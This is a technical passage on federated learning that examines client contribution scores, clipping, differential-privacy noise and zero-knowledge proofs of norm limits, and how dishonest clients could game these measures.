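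The combined method also needs an external test set, and the server learns more from the overlapping sums than it would from one total. In the paper's five-client example, one group contains clients 1, 3 and 4 and another contains clients 1, 4 and 5. Subtracting one sum from the other gives the exact difference between the updates of clients 3 and 5. The groups are chosen so that no combination of sums from one round isolates a single client, but Xhemrishi and colleagues warn that this protection may weaken late in training, when a client's model hardly changes between rounds.

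### Scores that clients calculate

Under secure aggregation, a client knows more than the server because it also knows its own update. Pejó, Biczók and Ács pointed out in 2021 that each client can therefore test four models: the old global model $M_0$, the new one $M$, the old model with only its own update $U_i$ added, and the new model with that update removed. $U_i$ already includes the client's weight in the average. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues base two scores on these four models, where $v$ is a model's performance on a test set.

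The first score, Fair-Private, averages what the client adds when it comes last and what it adds when it comes first:

$$a_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{last}_i + \text{first}_i), \qquad \text{last}_i = v(M) - v(M - U_i), \qquad \text{first}_i = v(M_0 + U_i) - v(M_0)$$

The server rescales these values so that they add up to $v(M)$. In the earlier example, clients A and B have the same digits and client C has the rest. If the tested models reach the accuracies assumed there, A and B each add 0 when they come last and 0.70 when they come first, and C adds 0.30 both times. The averages are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, which are exactly the Shapley values. With more clients the match is approximate, because the Shapley value also counts the positions in between.

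Each client calculates its own Fair-Private score, so it can simply report a higher one. The second score, Everybody-Else, uses what client $j$ reports about all the others together:

$$b_j = \frac{[v(M) - v(M_0 + U_j)] + [v(M - U_j) - v(M_0)]}{2}$$

Client $i$'s score is proportional to the sum of the reports from all clients except $i$, and the scores are again rescaled to add up to $v(M)$. A client can't raise its own score directly, but it can gain by understating the others' value, as described above.

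If clients report honestly and both totals are positive, the two scores rank clients identically. This is because $a_j + b_j = v(M) - v(M_0)$, so each Everybody-Else report is the total improvement minus the client's own Fair-Private value. The payments can still differ greatly, because Everybody-Else pays almost equally when there are many clients. For example, if nine clients' values $a_i$ add up to the total improvement, a client that adds nothing gets 10.9% of the reward under Everybody-Else, and a client that adds twice the average gets 11.3%. Under Fair-Private, they would get 0% and 22.2%.

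The experiments used three sets of medical images and CIFAR-10, with nine clients and non-IID data. The table shows rank correlations with approximate Shapley values after ten rounds:

| Data | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Brain scans | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Tissue samples | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
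| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The small differences between the two new scores are unexpected given the formulas, but they don't affect the comparison with leave-one-out. We can learn little about update-based scores from the cosine column, because it compares whole models. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues also measured how far the scores were from the Shapley values, but they first subtracted the lowest score from all the others. This removes the constant that makes Everybody-Else payments nearly equal, so their test couldn't detect this near-equality.

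With 15 clients instead of six, the correlation on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.96 to 0.86 for Everybody-Else and from 0.79 to 0.43 for leave-one-out. Correlations with Shapley values from complete retraining with nine clients ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 for Everybody-Else and from 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out.

All three scores require a representative test set that every client can use. If clients tested models on their own data instead, they could disagree about the same update. Pejó, Biczók and Ács note that an honest update from a different data distribution might then look malicious.

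### Clipping

Clipping shortens every update above a limit $c$ and leaves its direction unchanged:

$$\text{clip}(\Delta_i, c) = \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right)$$

With a clipping limit of 1, updates with norms of 0.6, 1.2 and 5 come out with norms of 0.6, 1 and 1. A server that sees only the clipped updates can't tell the last two apart by size. If the limit is below every client's norm, all the clipped updates have the same size, so the server can't use size to rate clients. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, set the limit at half the average norm, so a typical update was clipped. With one image network, this lowered accuracy by 0.2% on IID handwriting data and 3.6% on non-IID handwriting data. On CIFAR-10, the losses were 4.8% (IID) and 7.3% (non-IID).

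Clipping also limits what clients gain by scaling up their updates. In the earlier example with nine identical honest updates of length 1, a random update of length 9 had a cosine of 0.71 with the aggregate, as high as that of the honest updates. Clipping the random update to length 1 reduces its cosine to 0.11. But a client whose honest update has length 0.6 can still scale it up to 1, and clipping doesn't affect an update that imitates the aggregate and stays within the limit.

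A fixed limit on update norms becomes too loose as updates shrink during training. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) instead sets the limit at 1.5 times the median norm that clients report. A minority of clients can't move this median very far by reporting false norms. The limit ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for a digit-recognition network and from 1.96 to 2.81 for a CIFAR-10 network. A client whose update has the median norm could still scale it up by half.

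### Noise larger than the update

Clipping is usually the first step towards differential privacy, a formal limit on what an algorithm's output reveals. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of data that differ only in one client's data. An algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private at the client level if, for every set of outputs $S$,

$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(A(D') \in S) + \delta$$

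A small $\varepsilon$ means that the output would be almost as likely without the client. Protecting single examples instead of whole clients is often enough for hospitals, where each patient is one example among many, but not for phones, where all the data belong to one person. Clipping limits how much one client can change the result, and random noise then hides that change. The server can still score the original updates if it adds the noise after combining them, but if clients add it before uploading, the noise affects every score.

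Noise that is small for each parameter can be large for the whole update. With $d$ parameters and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each, the norm of the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The MNIST network in the Fed-PCA tests had 159,010 parameters, so $\sigma = 0.01$ would give noise with a norm of about 4. By comparison, the median-based limit that Lycklama and colleagues used for digit recognition was never above 0.86, although their network was different.

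The noise is almost at right angles to the update, so their squared norms approximately add. After noise is added, updates with norms of 0.5 and 1 have norms of 4.02 and 4.11, so the larger norm is only 2% above the smaller instead of double. A server that knows $\sigma$ exactly can subtract the expected 15.9 from the squared norm and recover the original to within about 0.06. But if a client adds 1% more noise than prescribed, its squared norm appears 0.32 too high.

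Noise also lowers cosine similarity. If two updates have the same norm and a true cosine of $\rho$, their expected cosine after both add noise is about

$$\rho \cdot \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2 + \sigma^2 d}$$

For two updates with norm 1 and a true cosine of 0.5, this gives:

| Noise per parameter | Norm of the noise | Cosine after noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
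| 0.01 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 19.9 | 0.001 |

Two random vectors of this length typically have a cosine of about ±0.0025, so a cosine of 0.03 still shows that the updates are related, but 0.001 doesn't. This helps explain why honest clients that added a lot of noise received almost no weight in the Fed-PCA tests.

Added noise makes the cosine depend on an update's length. At $\sigma = 0.01$, doubling an update's norm from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubles its cosine with a noise-free reference, because the same amount of noise changes the direction of a longer update less. Clients can therefore raise their cosine by scaling their updates up to the clipping limit.

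Strong privacy requires far more noise than this. The standard formula for Gaussian noise gives $\sigma \approx 4.8$ for hiding a single update with norm at most 1, when $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. In the same network, that noise has a norm of about 1,900, so no individual score would be usable. Each client can add much less noise when it only has to protect a sum over thousands of clients, but secure aggregation then has to hide the individual updates.

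Some systems add noise at every local training step instead. According to *Noise-Aware Algorithm for Heterogeneous Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024), the noise variance in the final update grows with the number of steps and the square of the learning rate, and also depends on the batch size. Two clients with the same $\varepsilon$ can therefore have very different amounts of noise, and an update may have a larger norm only because the client took more steps. Usynin, Rueckert and Kaissis (2023) note in *Incentivising the federation* that noise can particularly affect atypical but informative examples, which makes their usefulness difficult to assess.

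### When averaging over rounds helps

Averaging a client's updates over $T$ rounds divides the norm of independent noise by $\sqrt{T}$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, averaging over sixteen rounds reduces the noise norm from 4 to 1, which raises the cosine in the example from 0.03 to 0.25. This works only if the client's updates point in much the same direction from round to round. Averaging the sixteen cosines instead would give a steadier result, but one still near 0.03. At the stronger noise level, averaging over even 1,000 rounds would only reduce the noise norm from 1,900 to about 60.

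Averaging a client's uploads doesn't reduce the noise if the total privacy loss has to stay fixed. Each additional upload reveals more, so the noise variance in each upload has to grow in proportion to the number of uploads. If a client uploads 16 times, each upload needs 16 times the variance, and the average is as noisy as a single upload would have been.

For scores based on test loss, more measurements can make the result worse. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data value estimation on private gradients*, estimated Shapley values and similar scores by repeatedly measuring how noisy gradients changed a model's performance. With $k$ measurements, each gradient needs noise variance proportional to $k$. In the two models they analysed, the loss depends on roughly the square of the noise, so the variance of each measured loss grows with $k^2$. Averaging the measurements divides this variance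 by $k$, so the variance of the final score still grows with $k$. In their experiments, the resulting scores were hardly better than random choice at identifying wrong labels.

They mix each new noisy gradient with the average of the client's earlier ones, so that the noise is correlated between measurements. One version keeps the uncertainty bounded however large $k$ becomes. It improved the detection of wrong labels, including in federated learning, but it still needs test data to measure performance. Reducing the uncertainty also doesn't restore the values the clients would have had without noise.

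### Proofs that a hidden update respects a limit

Under secure aggregation, the server cannot clip clients' updates, and a dishonest client can ignore an instruction to clip its own. In experiments by Lycklama and colleagues, one client could make a model misread sevens as ones in a single round by multiplying its update by 30, but a limit on the update's norm prevented this.

RoFL enforces the limit on an update's norm with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. The client first sends a commitment to each entry of its update, which hides the number and prevents the client from changing it later. Adding the commitments gives a commitment to the sum, so the server can check that the masked uploads match the commitments. The client then proves that the norm of the committed numbers is below the limit. If the proof fails,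 the server discards the upload and flags the client.

Newer systems reduce the overhead of such proofs. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) needs three exchanges of messages per sum, compared with 9 to 13 for an earlier system with 1,000 clients, but each client does about 1.6 times as much computation. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) ties the proof directly to the encrypted upload and avoids a separate range proof for every entry.

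Proofs about an update's direction are harder to combine with hiding updates from the server. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes how a server can prove that it correctly excluded clients with low cosine similarity. Outsiders learn neither the updates nor who was excluded, but the server sees every update. Doing the same on hidden updates would take a lot of computation, because even comparing two numbers must take the same steps whatever their values, or the running time could reveal those values.

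A proof that an update is within a norm limit does not show how the client produced it. Random values, a reused broadcast, an update of zeros and an update trained on wrong labels can all pass. Ma and colleagues state that malicious clients can still misreport their inputs within the permitted range. In RoFL's tests, an attacker that took part in every round and stayed within the limit could still train the model to misclassify rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style. The attack reached 50% success after 75 rounds. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a norm limit strict enough to stop this would also prevent the model from learning honest clients' rare data.

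A proof that the norm of a client's update is at most a stated value wouldn't make a norm-based rating trustworthy, because a client that wants a high rating would state a norm larger than its real one. A proof of the exact norm wouldn't help either, since the client could scale its update up to the maximum allowed norm and prove that norm truthfully.
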